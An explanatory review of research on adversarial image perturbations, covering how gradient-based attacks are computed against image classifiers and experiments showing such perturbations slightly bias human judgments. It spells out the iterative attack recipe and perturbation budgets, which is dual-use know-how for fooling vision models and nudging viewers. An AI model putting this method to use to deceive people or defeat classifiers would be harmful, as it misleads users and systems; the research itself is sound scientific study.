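# Subtle adversarial image perturbations that bias human perception

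## What are adversarial images, and what did the first test on people find?

An adversarial image is a picture, usually a photograph, with a small computed change meant to make an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation. It tends to look like faint noise to a person, and the subject of the picture is still clear. But the program may label an elephant a clock with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated the effect in 2013, and most researchers thought that only machines had this weakness.

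Google researchers have tested that assumption twice. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed people perturbed photographs for a fraction of a second. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) added experiments in which people could look for as long as they liked. Both papers report that patterns computed to mislead machines also shift people's answers in the same direction, though far more weakly.

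### Computing a perturbation

The programs are artificial neural networks trained to name the object in an image, called "models" from here on. A model receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers from 0 to 255, with three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 256 by 256 pixels therefore has 196,608 numbers. The model puts them through many layers of arithmetic, using constants (its parameters) that were fixed during training. It then outputs a probability for every class it can name, such as 0.93 for "dog" and 0.02 for "cat", with all the probabilities adding up to 1.

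Changing one of the input numbers slightly shifts the probabilities slightly. Calculus gives the direction and steepness of that shift for every input number at once, in a list called the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, whereas an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer and so lowers the probability of the correct class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a specific wrong class, called the target class, and raises its probability. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) define both formally in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*. For a model f that correctly labels an image i as l, an untargeted attack needs a small perturbation δ such that f(i + δ) ≠ l, and a targeted attack needs a small δ such that f(i + δ) = t, where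 t is the target class.

The size of a perturbation is usually measured by the most that any one pixel value may change, written ε (epsilon). With ε = 2, a red value of 120 can end up anywhere between 118 and 122. The method is effective because the attacker can change every value in the picture, choosing whether to raise or lower each of nearly two hundred thousand values so that the tiny effects add up. In a well-known example that Elsayed's team reproduces, the change that made a model label a panda a "gibbon" was smaller than one step on the 0–255 scale, too fine for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store.

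Both Google papers use the same recipe, the iterative fast gradient sign method. It starts from the clean image X₀ and repeats one step:

Xₙ = clip( Xₙ₋₁ − α · sign(∇J(Xₙ₋₁)), between X₀ − ε and X₀ + ε )

Here J is −log P(target class | X), a loss that falls as the target's probability rises, and ∇J is its gradient. Each step uses only the sign of each gradient entry, moving the corresponding pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that lowers the loss. Clipping then keeps each value within ε of its original. Elsayed and colleagues set α to 2 and, for most of their images, ε to 32, so a pixel value needed at least sixteen steps to reach its limit.

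The change to an adversarial image does not have to be invisible. Elsayed and colleagues insist on this because a definition that required invisibility, or that counted any departure from human judgment as the machine's error, would rule out adversarial images for people before any experiment. They counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the clean photograph.

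### From one model to another

Computing the gradient used to make adversarial images requires access to the model's parameters, and nobody has that kind of access to a brain. Trial and error also looks unpromising because, as Wichmann and Geirhos note, human responses vary at random and depend on what the person has just seen.

The question was still worth asking because adversarial perturbations can transfer, meaning they can affect models that played no part in computing them. By 2018 researchers had found that an image computed against one model often misleads another with a different design or different training data, and sometimes even a different kind of program, such as a decision tree. An image computed to fool several models at once (an ensemble) is more likely to fool a new one. A perturbation that transfers this widely may contain something that actually resembles the target class,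 and the human brain might respond to it as other models do.

There were also visual hints of this. When other researchers computed perturbations that had to keep working after rotation or a change of viewpoint, the results began to look meaningful to people. An image of a cat, altered so that models would classify it as a computer, gained computer-like features, and a patch meant to make models classify images as toasters looked somewhat like a toaster.

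### The 2018 experiment

Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten convolutional networks of six different designs at once. Such networks scan an image with small filters. They combined the networks' output probabilities by taking the geometric mean. One very low probability pulls this mean down, so a perturbation scored well only if it worked on nearly all the networks.

The team placed a layer in front of each model to imitate the blur of the eye. Human vision is sharp near the centre of gaze and coarser further out, so a viewer would miss fine detail at the edge of a picture. The layer blurred each part of the image according to the viewing distance, the size of the picture on the screen and measurements of the macaque visual system. The gradient could pass through the layer, so the attack had to work with detail that a person could resolve. It is doubtful how much the blur contributed, because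 Veerabadran and colleagues could not detect a reliable gain from it in their later experiments.

The photographs came from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 narrow classes such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever". Few people could name those, so the team merged some of them into six familiar classes and paired cat with dog, spider with snake, and broccoli with cabbage. They removed photographs whose colours alone revealed the class, especially those with large green lawns, nearly all of which showed dogs.

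Thirty-eight people took part, all recruited from the researchers' own institution but not involved in the team's projects. Each sat 61 cm from a screen in a dim room and looked at a cross. A photograph about 15 cm wide then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. These patterns, called masks, cut short any further processing of the picture. The participant then had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". This is called a forced choice because the participant must pick one answer even if neither seems right.

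The team showed the images only briefly for two reasons. First, people who have plenty of time to look at a clear photograph almost never confuse a cat with a dog, so a small bias would be hard to detect in their answers. Second, the visual cortex has far more feedback connections than forward ones, while the ten models pass information only forward. A very short exposure leaves the feedback little time to act, which should make the brain behave more like the models.

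Each session mixed four kinds of picture, including clean photographs as a baseline and perturbed photographs. The perturbed photographs carried a pattern that pushed the models towards the other member of the pair, from dog to cat or from cat to dog. The pattern had ε = 32, an eighth of the full pixel scale, and people could see it on the screen.

Lower accuracy on the perturbed photographs would not prove much by itself, because any pattern laid over a picture makes it harder to recognize. So another set of photographs had the same kind of perturbation turned upside down. Flipping keeps the amount and texture of the noise but breaks its alignment with the object, and it removes nearly all of the effect on models. On two models outside the ensemble, the flipped patterns produced the target answer at most 1.5% of the time. If people do worse with the upright pattern than with the flipped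 one, the amount of noise cannot be the reason.

With only two buttons, a participant will still often press "cat" just because the picture wasn't clearly a dog, even if nothing about it looked like a cat. For the last condition, the team therefore used photographs of something else, such as an aeroplane, and perturbed them towards cat or dog with a slightly larger ε of 40. Participants still had to choose "cat" or "dog", although neither was correct. If the perturbation had merely spoiled the image, they would have chosen the target class half the time.

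They matched it more than 50% of the time for all three pairs, and each difference was statistically significant. The excess over 50% is the perceptual bias. Elsayed and colleagues show it in a bar chart but do not state the values in the text. In reading notes under the same title, Feng (2023) puts it at roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, but this is only an estimate. The bias was largest for spider and snake and smallest for broccoli and cabbage. People also answered fastest where the bias was largest, which the team interpreted as a sign of confidence.

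When the right answer was available, average accuracy was lower on perturbed photographs than on clean ones. The drop relative to the flipped control was clear for cat and dog and for broccoli and cabbage (p < 0.001 for each) and borderline for spider and snake (p = 0.05). The table shows how many participants did worse, alongside results for the two outside models, an ordinary network and one trained partly on adversarial images. The last column gives the share of perturbed photographs that each model assigned to the target class.

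| Class pair | Participants | Less accurate on perturbed than on clean | Less accurate on perturbed than on flipped | Attack success on the two outside models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat / dog | 35 | 29 | 22 | 87%, 89% |
| Spider / snake | 24 | 19 | 16 | 85%, 87% |
| Broccoli / cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 | 57%, 74% |

If the perturbations had no effect on people, each of the middle columns would include about half the participants. The counts against the flipped control are higher, but not dramatically. The machines gave the attacker's answer most of the time.

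A few individual images fooled people much more often. Slides by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues for a September 2018 talk, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Human*, include a picture of a dog. All seven people who saw the perturbed version called it a cat, as did two of the seven who saw the clean version. Four of six people took a perturbed spider for a snake. When the team later showed that spider to 13 people with more time to look, none of them did, and the team concluded that transfer "mostly vanishes" with long viewing. These are the most striking examples in the set, and one spider is weak evidence for a general claim about long viewing.

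### How much weight the result can bear

Experiment 1 in the 2023 paper is a second analysis of the 2018 data, so the brief-exposure finding still rests on a single laboratory experiment. The two papers report the same 38 participants, class pairs and exposure times, and the 2018 paper first presented the experiment, according to the 2023 paper's data availability note.

In their reanalysis, Veerabadran and colleagues pooled the three class pairs and estimated that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on perturbed images than on flipped ones (a 95% confidence interval for the difference in means). The standardised effect is d = 0.66, meaning the two averages are about two-thirds of a standard deviation apart, which psychologists usually call a medium-sized effect. The interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the test apparently treats each person's results on each class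 pair as a separate case, 91 in all, although many came from the same people.

Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison leaves other explanations open. People may have noticed only that the picture was a poorer example of its own class. The 2018 aeroplane-type trials are good evidence against this, since they had no right answer and people still leaned towards the target. It is harder to rule out that a perturbation as large as ε = 32 might cover up details that separate a dog from a cat, perhaps the shape of the muzzle, while the flipped pattern covers some other part of the picture and does less harm. In that case, the extra errors would come from missing information rather than from any hint of "cat".

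To look into this, the team reran the cat and dog task with 50 people recruited online and no time limit. Participants misclassified 13.5% of perturbed images and 8.9% of flipped ones. The difference is modest but real (d = 0.45), which is hard to reconcile with the earlier statement that the effect mostly vanishes when people take their time. The perturbations may have hidden detail that people needed, or they may have biased people toward the target class. The check cannot separate these explanations, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that hidden detail may account for part of the original effect. The aeroplane-type trials are therefore better evidence that the perturbations steer people's choices, though the bias there seems to have been small.

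Wichmann and Geirhos have a more basic objection, to the conditions of the 2018 experiment. Participants got only about 75% of answers right at baseline, where guessing would give 50%, so they were already near the limit of what they could see. In their own object recognition tests, Wichmann and Geirhos show each image for 200 milliseconds, about three times as long as in the 2018 experiment. The images were also large, spanning 14.2 degrees of the visual field. The central fovea, the sharpest part of the retina, covers about 2 degrees, so participants saw much of each image with their peripheral vision. They also always had to choose between related classes.

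Wichmann and Geirhos call the choices made in the experiment sensible for studying small effects under extreme conditions, and they accept that perturbations of this size are more than arbitrary noise to people. They object to readers who cite the study as proof that humans have adversarial examples in the sense that machines do, which they think exceedingly unlikely. A reviewer had already questioned the time limit. In the reviews that the machine-learning conference NIPS published for *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), the third reviewer pointed out that people generally see the world without a time limit, and that cats and dogs look alike in a very short glimpse.

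The team balanced the targets within each session, so the resemblance between cats and dogs cannot by itself explain why people leaned towards whichever of the two the attacker had picked. The resemblance does limit how far the finding applies, because when people could choose the correct name, the only alternative was a closely related one. When the picture showed an unrelated object, people could not choose its name. The 2018 experiment therefore did not test whether a perturbation would make anyone choose "dog" over "aeroplane" for a picture of an aeroplane.

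## Do small perturbations still shift judgments when people can look for as long as they like?

Small perturbations still shift people's judgments by a few percentage points when there is no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues found this in Experiments 2 to 4 of their paper, each with about 390 people. They used values of ε from 2 to 16, whereas the 2018 experiment had mostly used 32. They also changed the task from naming a picture to comparing two altered versions of the same photograph and choosing, for example, the one that looked more like a cat.

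### How the team made the images

The team took photographs from two public collections, Microsoft COCO and OpenImages, and attacked six accurate models together. For each photograph, they averaged the raw scores that the six models assigned to each of ImageNet's 1,000 narrow classes. As in 2018, they merged some of these into familiar classes, this time nine, such as dog, bottle and truck. The probability of "dog" is the combined probability of 120 breeds. If Sᵢ is the average score for narrow class i, then

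P(dog) = (sum of exp Sᵢ over the 120 breeds) / (sum of exp Sᵢ over all 1,000 classes)

Raising log P for the target class y is the same as lowering the loss −log P, so the attack is the 2018 rule with one addition, tₙ:

Xₙ = clip( Xₙ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ log P(y | tₙ(Xₙ₋₁))), between X₀ − ε and X₀ + ε )

The new term is a random geometric transformation. Before computing each gradient, the team rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its width and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. Participants would be using their own screens at different distances and angles, and a pattern that worked at only one size and position might have had no effect on them. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) introduced the technique because ordinary perturbations often stopped working when the viewpoint changed. The technique may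 also have helped because perturbations computed this way tend to look more meaningful to people.

For example, suppose that a pixel's red value is 120 and ε is 2. Let the step size α be 1, as in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which introduced the method. If a slightly higher red value would raise the target's probability, the gradient is positive and the value goes up to 121. A second positive gradient takes it to 122. A third would take it to 123, but clipping returns it to 122, the highest value allowed. At the fourth step the picture has a different rotation and size, so the gradient might be negative, which would lower the value to 121.

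A change of 2 levels is less than 1% of the scale. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at 16 or below in most of their work because people see such perturbations as slight noise, if they notice them at all. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) provides some direct evidence on visibility, though for a different kind of computed noise, meant to protect photographs of faces. In its user study, 26 volunteers saw each original beside its altered copy. When no pixel value had changed by more than 4 levels, they did no better than chance at telling which was which. Participants in the 2023 experiments probably could not make out the ε = 2 patterns either, though many of those at ε = 16 are visible on a careful look.

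### One photograph, two versions

Online participants saw two pictures side by side under a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The pictures stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key for left or right. Each person judged 96 test pairs and eight easy checks, such as an unaltered picture of a dog beside a picture of a cat. If someone failed one check (two in Experiment 4), the software ended the session and the team discarded their answers.

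Both pictures might show the same omelette with different perturbations, so the omelette itself could not help anyone decide which was more cat-like. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, recall that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

In Experiment 2, each photograph already showed the class that participants were asked about. For a photograph of a cat, the team computed one version to raise the models' probability of "cat" and another to lower it. People find it natural to say which of two cats is more cat-like. But the perturbations may simply have sharpened one picture and blurred the other, and people may have chosen the sharper one because it showed the cat more clearly.

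Experiment 3 used photographs of things outside the target class. One version of each photograph carried a perturbation towards the target class, and the other carried the same perturbation flipped left to right. This control was stricter than the 2018 one, which flipped the perturbation top to bottom, because the left and right sides of a photograph are usually more alike than its top and bottom. But two patterns of identical strength can differ in how much they stand out against a particular picture, and people did find the target versions more distorted than the flipped ones. A participant who was unsure what "cat-like" could mean for an omelette might have chosen the odder-looking picture and agreed with the models for the wrong reason. Veerabadran and colleagues report, however, that perceived distortion did not explain the choices.

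The design of Experiment 4 addresses both worries. The two versions of each picture had different targets, and the pairs of targets were cat and truck, sheep and chair, dog and bottle, and elephant and clock. For cat and truck, people chose the more cat-like picture in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Because ImageNet has 120 classes of dog and only seven of bottle, the team picked seven dog classes at random for each image, so that neither target had an advantage.

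Let a be the share of people who pick the cat version when asked for the more cat-like picture, and b the share who pick that same version when asked for the more truck-like one. With equal numbers of both questions, the share of answers that match the target is (a + 1 − b)/2, and the bias above 50% is (a − b)/2. Suppose the cat version is sharper and 70% of people choose it whatever the question. They match the target 70% of the time on the cat question and 30% on the truck question, for an average of 50%. Sharpness, distortion, brightness or a habit of pressing the left key therefore can't produce a bias unless people connect them with one of the two classes. This makes Experiment 4 the most important of the three, although its question is the strangest. People may have interpreted "cat-like" in different ways, which would add noise to their answers.

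### How large the bias is

People leaned towards the target in all three experiments. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the bias averaged over ε = 2, 4, 8 and 16. The effect sizes (d) are for ε = 2 alone, and a d of 0.2 usually counts as small.

| Experiment | Comparison version | Participants | Average bias (percentage points) | d at ε = 2 | Correlation with a model, pair by pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
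| 2 | Perturbed away from the class | 389 | 3–5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Same perturbation, flipped | 396 | 5–7 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Perturbed towards another class | 389 | 5–7 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Someone choosing at random would match the target on 48 of the 96 test pairs, on average. A bias of 6 percentage points would raise that to about 54.

The bias grew with the perturbation size, ε, in every experiment, and in Experiments 3 and 4 it grew faster for some classes than for others. In separate analyses, it was above chance for each of the four classes or class pairs in each experiment. Class seems to have mattered at least as much as ε. It accounted for 9 to 13% of the variation left after other factors, compared with 3 to 5% for ε. The comparison is rough because different people saw different classes, while everyone saw all four perturbation sizes.

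Even at ε = 2, the bias was statistically reliable in all three experiments, but it was tiny. In Experiment 4, people chose the target version on 52% of trials at this size, while a model that the team had not used to make the images selected it on 85.3%. In points above chance, the model's bias was more than ten times as large as the human one. Inattention must explain some of the gap, since blind guesses pull the average towards 50%, but it cannot explain much. If people had guessed blindly on a fifth of the trials, their bias on the rest would still have been only 2.5 points.

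In his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the team, tried an ε = 2 pair on a live audience. He estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the cat version than for the truck version, a split of roughly 60 to 40. That effect is much bigger than in the experiment, but he tested only one pair and counted by eye, and the audience could see each other's hands.

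People made relatively few mistakes when classifying single altered images, even at ε = 16. The bias appears when they are asked a question that the obvious content of the photograph doesn't answer.

The correlations in the last column of the table compare people with a model outside the ensemble, pair by pair. The pairs that moved the model most also tended to move people most, but only slightly. The correlations probably understate the match. Each experiment used about 1,500 pairs, so on average only about 24 people can have judged each one. With so few answers, chance alone shifts a pair's score by about ten percentage points, which is more than the average bias. Even a model that predicted the true bias of every pair would have correlated only modestly with these scores.

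For the same reason, we can tell little from the data about which individual pairs worked. Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether a few unusually effective images had produced the result of Experiment 4. In almost all conditions, the effects across images showed no clear departure from a bell curve. A few extreme images are therefore unlikely to explain the result, but this check would not reveal milder differences between images.

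### Does forced choice create the agreement?

Blind guessing would only bring participants to 50%, but because they could not answer "neither", they might have relied on a trivial resemblance to give an answer that nobody would otherwise give.

Many psychologists see this sensitivity as the reason to use forced choice. A person can pick up part of a signal without being able to report it, and a free description would miss that part. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, point to patients with damage to the visual cortex who cannot say what orientation a line has, yet answer correctly when asked whether it is horizontal or vertical. Their own experiments used distorted voice commands that a speech-recognition program could recognize but listeners in an earlier study could not write down. Listeners could still tell these recordings from the same recordings played backwards,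 and could finish familiar phrases or solve simple sums spoken in them.

The answer choices can also determine the result, as a dispute about more conspicuous adversarial images shows. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) mostly used pictures that look like abstract patterns or coloured static but that a model confidently labels as, say, a bagel. In the first experiment, people guessed the machine's label for each of 48 patterns. When they chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of participants agreed with the machine more often than chance.

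Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed these data and pointed out that the 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. The average participant chose the machine's label for only about 10% of the images, where chance would give 2%. They then took ten of the patterns and replaced the random wrong labels with ones that suited the picture. For example, a model had labelled a glowing orange curve "volcano", so they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives. Agreement fell to 28.5%, where chance was 25%, compared with 49.8% for another group who saw the same patterns with random alternatives. People had apparently been ruling out labels that did not fit the colour or general shape. In a later experiment, they used images that at least nine out of ten models labelled alike, and with well-chosen alternatives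 people agreed with the models less often than expected by chance.

Firestone objected in a signed review, which the journal published alongside the paper by Dujmović and colleagues. He argued that they had hand-picked labels that people would find tempting, and that 28.5% was still above chance. He wrote that he had claimed only that such images are not totally unrecognizable to people. Dujmović's team replied that the 2019 paper had gone further, with phrases such as "surprisingly universal agreement". Both sides accept that people were making educated guesses from features such as colour, but they disagree about how much such guesses show about human vision.

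Much of this criticism does not apply to the 2023 experiments. Their participants saw one label and two nearly identical pictures, so they could not do well by ruling out labels that clashed with the photograph. Veerabadran and colleagues also reported the average share of matching answers, the measure that Dujmović and colleagues recommend. Their perturbations were of a kind that Zhou and Firestone had expected people to be unable to interpret. The two doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. That perturbation was even smaller than ε = 2, so nobody has shown that they were wrong about the panda, but people evidently can respond to tiny changes spread over a whole picture.

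It is less clear what people respond to. A perturbation towards "truck" might add a few straight edges, and one towards "cat" a little fur-like texture. People who picked up on either, even unconsciously, could choose correctly in Experiment 4 without any impression of a truck or a cat. All four pairs in that experiment paired an animal with a manufactured object, so a cue as crude as "soft" or "angular" might have been enough. Neither of the other two experiments included perturbations towards two similar classes, such as cat and dog, which would have been the counterpart of the harder labels.

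The 2023 data also don't show whether participants chose from a faint impression or a deliberate search. They had two almost identical pictures side by side, unlimited time, and instructions saying that the team would compare their answers with a machine's. Some may have looked for differences and guessed which picture a computer would call a cat. The wording may not matter much, because agreement hardly changed when Zhou and Firestone asked people simply to label the patterns instead of guessing the machine's answer. Confidence ratings would help, but the 2023 participants could press only left or right. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings in a later untimed test, reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by letting people mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

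## Why do the perturbations affect people, and how strong can the effect become?

One possible reason people and models respond to the same perturbations is that the models are built somewhat like the visual system. Convolutional networks loosely imitate it with small filters that each respond to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, and later layers that combine these responses into larger patterns. The visual cortex also works up from small local features to whole objects.

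Engineers borrowed the other main design, self-attention, from language processing. A self-attention model cuts the image into patches and treats them like words in a sentence. To update its description of one patch, it calculates how relevant every patch is to that one and takes an average weighted by relevance. Opposite corners of a picture can therefore affect each other in a single step, which is unlike anything in the visual system.

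Veerabadran and colleagues trained a convolutional model and a self-attention model on the same data. The two were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%, respectively). The team then repeated Experiment 4, in which people compare two versions of a photograph perturbed toward different targets, using perturbations from each model separately. People matched the target 51.5% of the time with the convolutional model and 52.5% with the self-attention model. Both figures are reliably above 50%, but the difference between them is not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

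In Experiment 5, 396 people saw the two models' images side by side and chose the one that looked more like the target class, such as bird. Both images had the same target class and the same ε of 16. People chose the self-attention version 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance, a large effect (d = 0.91).

The gap was one point in separate tests but more than ten in a direct comparison, which is odd. The design may explain much of this. Experiment 4 used two opposing questions, so a preference for the more conspicuous picture would cancel out. Experiment 5 used only one question per pair, so the same preference would count in full. The self-attention perturbations do look more structured. The team found no difference in brightness or contrast between the two sets of images, but people could still have been choosing whichever picture had more visible structure.

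Much of that structure lies along edges. An automatic edge detector found more edges in the perturbations from the self-attention model (d = 0.68). People tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength accounts for less than 3% of the variation in preferences.

The self-attention model also relied slightly more on shape than the convolutional model did. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The self-attention model classified by shape in 46.9% of cases and the convolutional model in 41.7%. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, people classify by shape almost every time, so neither model is close to them on this measure.

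### A shared sensitivity

Since two very different designs both produce images that sway people, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that a resemblance to the brain's wiring cannot be the main reason. They think people and models are both sensitive to "higher-order statistics" of natural images. Simple statistics include the average brightness of a picture and how similar neighbouring pixels tend to be. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels at once, such as the way short pieces of edge line up to form an ear, or the fine grain of fur. A model learns many of these regularities because they help it predict the label, and people presumably learn many of them too. A perturbation might then add faint traces of the regularities that usually accompany the target class.

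This is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly by elimination. The team varied the design of the models and kept the training data the same. Nobody tested whether removing a particular regularity from the perturbations would remove their effect on people. Apart from the small contribution of edges, we don't know which regularities matter.

Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial images if it sometimes fails on noisy or naturally varied pictures. People do sometimes fail on such pictures, so by this argument they must have adversarial images too. But the argument gives no reason to expect that the same images would fool both people and models.

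The team also suggests reasons why people respond so much more weakly than models do. People learn from a richer world than photographs and use their eyes for much more than naming objects. Typical models also have no explicit representation of depth or separate objects and lack the feedback connections of the visual cortex. Other researchers have found that models become harder to fool when they resemble people more in any of these respects, for example when they train on more data or on several tasks at once. Wichmann and Geirhos doubt that feedback is essential, because a deep enough network without feedback can compute anything that a network with feedback computes in a limited time.

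### Perturbations from robust models

Adversarial training is a more direct way to make a model harder to fool. At each step, the trainer attacks the current model and then adjusts its parameters so that it gives the correct label despite the attack. Formally, training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

average over training images of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a photograph, y is its correct label, and the loss L is high when the model f_θ gives y a low probability. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation δ within the limit can cause. A model trained this way is called robust, and one trained only on ordinary images is called standard.

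Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how perturbations from robust models affect people. They gave each perturbation an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They used a standard ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and others of the same design that they had trained against perturbations with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

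The 119 participants, recruited online, saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, with no mask after it. They then picked one of nine labels (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect), with no time limit. The correct label was always among the nine, unlike in the aeroplane-type trials of 2018.

The most effective perturbations came from the model trained at a budget of 3. With an L2 budget of 30 for the images, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. In a separate set of images with chosen targets, they named the target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When the starting pictures came from the internet and social media, they named the target 55% of the time. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target, within the same budget, had no measurable effect. The standard model's perturbations did not push people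 towards the target either.

Display times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people abandoned the original class, so this effect does not depend on a very short glimpse. The team did not test unlimited viewing.

Since the models shared an architecture, their training must explain why perturbations made with some of them influenced people and those made with the standard one did not. This fits the view that learned regularities matter more than architecture. It also suggests that a standard model relies on many regularities that people ignore, and that attacks on it mostly exploit those. Adversarial training makes the model rely on them less, so an attacker has to change something that people also use.

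McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found a similar pattern between models. They used networks to predict brain-scan responses to photographs, then computed small perturbations that would change those predictions. Perturbations from standard networks did not transfer to networks of other designs, while those from robust networks did and looked more meaningful. They did not show the perturbed images to anyone in a scanner, so the predicted changes in brain responses remain untested.

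Strong perturbations seem to do more than hide the original animal. Hiding it might explain why people abandon the correct name, but not why they so often choose the target. Further evidence comes from *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024), which reversed the attack by using a robust model to strengthen the correct class in photographs of animals. People became better at naming the animals as the L2 budget rose to 20. Ordinary adjustments to lighting and contrast did not help, even though they changed the pictures more.

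The team then used the method to teach beginners to tell apart moth species, skin lesions or tissue samples. The training pictures were easy and enhanced at first and became harder over time. On new, unaltered pictures, the beginners' accuracy above chance was 33 to 72% higher than that of people who had trained on ordinary pictures. The choice of easier pictures contributed to this gain, so it was not due to the perturbations alone.

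### Why the standard models' effect is so easy to miss

Perturbations from the standard model had no targeted effect in the naming task, but perturbations from standard models did bias people in the 2023 Google experiments. The difference in task can explain this. When someone compares two versions of an omelette picture, both show the same omelette, so even a slight difference can determine the choice. To change the name someone gives a single picture, the hint of "cat" has to outweigh all the evidence for "omelette".

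Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a person's impressions vary randomly along a bell curve, and that a perturbation makes one version of an image more cat-like by a twentieth of a standard deviation. When asked which version looks more like a cat, the person will pick that one 52% of the time, which an experiment with hundreds of people can detect. But if "omelette" normally beats "cat" by three standard deviations in a naming task, the same perturbation raises the chance of answering "cat" from 0.13% to 0.16%, which nobody would notice.

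The Google team also attacked six models together, whereas Gaziv and colleagues attacked one at a time. Perturbations made against a single model usually transfer less well, but using an ensemble isn't enough by itself. In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020), Yuan, Xiao and colleagues attacked an ensemble of 14 standard networks to make human faces look like monkey faces, and showed people each picture for 1.5 seconds. They describe these images as "essentially ineffective" on both people and monkey neurons, even with easily visible changes of about 28 levels per pixel value (root mean square). Perturbations worked better when the team computed them from a model fitted to recordings from monkey neurons. With the largest of these perturbations, face-selective neurons responded to 19% of the altered human faces much as they did to monkey faces.

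### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos believe that changing each pixel value in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the full scale cannot make a person see a crocodile. They call this the crocodile conjecture. Well-chosen changes of the same size will make a standard model label the photograph a crocodile. People, they argue, recognise objects largely by shape, and such small changes cannot change an object's outline. They admit that, strictly speaking, the answer is unknown.

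The robust-model results may look like a refutation, but the two teams measured size differently. Gaziv and colleagues used colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, which have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. If every value changes by the same amount e on the 0–1 scale, the L2 size is

√(150,528 × e²) = e × √150,528 ≈ 388e

A limit of 1% per value therefore allows an L2 size of at most 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. An L2 budget of 30 corresponds to 30/388 of the scale, or about 20 levels, per value.

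| Limit on the perturbation | Change per value, in levels out of 255 | L2 size for a 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2 (smallest in the 2023 Google experiments) | at most 2 | at most 3.0 |
| Crocodile conjecture (1%) | at most 2.55 | at most 3.9 |
| L2 budget of 9 | about 6 on average | 9 |
| ε = 16 (largest in Experiments 2 to 5) | at most 16 | at most 24 |
| L2 budget of 30 | about 20 on average | 30 |

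The averages are root mean squares, and an L2 budget allows the changes to be uneven. A budget of 30 would also be enough to turn 300 black pixels completely white and leave the other 49,876 unchanged. An attacker can therefore concentrate the changes where they alter a shape most, which a limit on each value prevents.

Gaziv and colleagues call a budget of 30 low because random noise of that size hardly affects recognition and two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. But 30 is nearly eight times the largest total change the conjecture allows. Even with their best model, people chose the target 10% of the time only when the budget reached about 9. The results therefore do not refute the conjecture, but they do not prove it either, because a model that matched human vision more closely might produce more effective perturbations.

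Wichmann and Geirhos say that proving them wrong would take a test in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking straight at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 1%. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came closest. They attacked a very robust model on 10,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, changing each pixel value by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the full range. The model mislabelled 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those images, and the team judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. In 39% of these 727, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the model.

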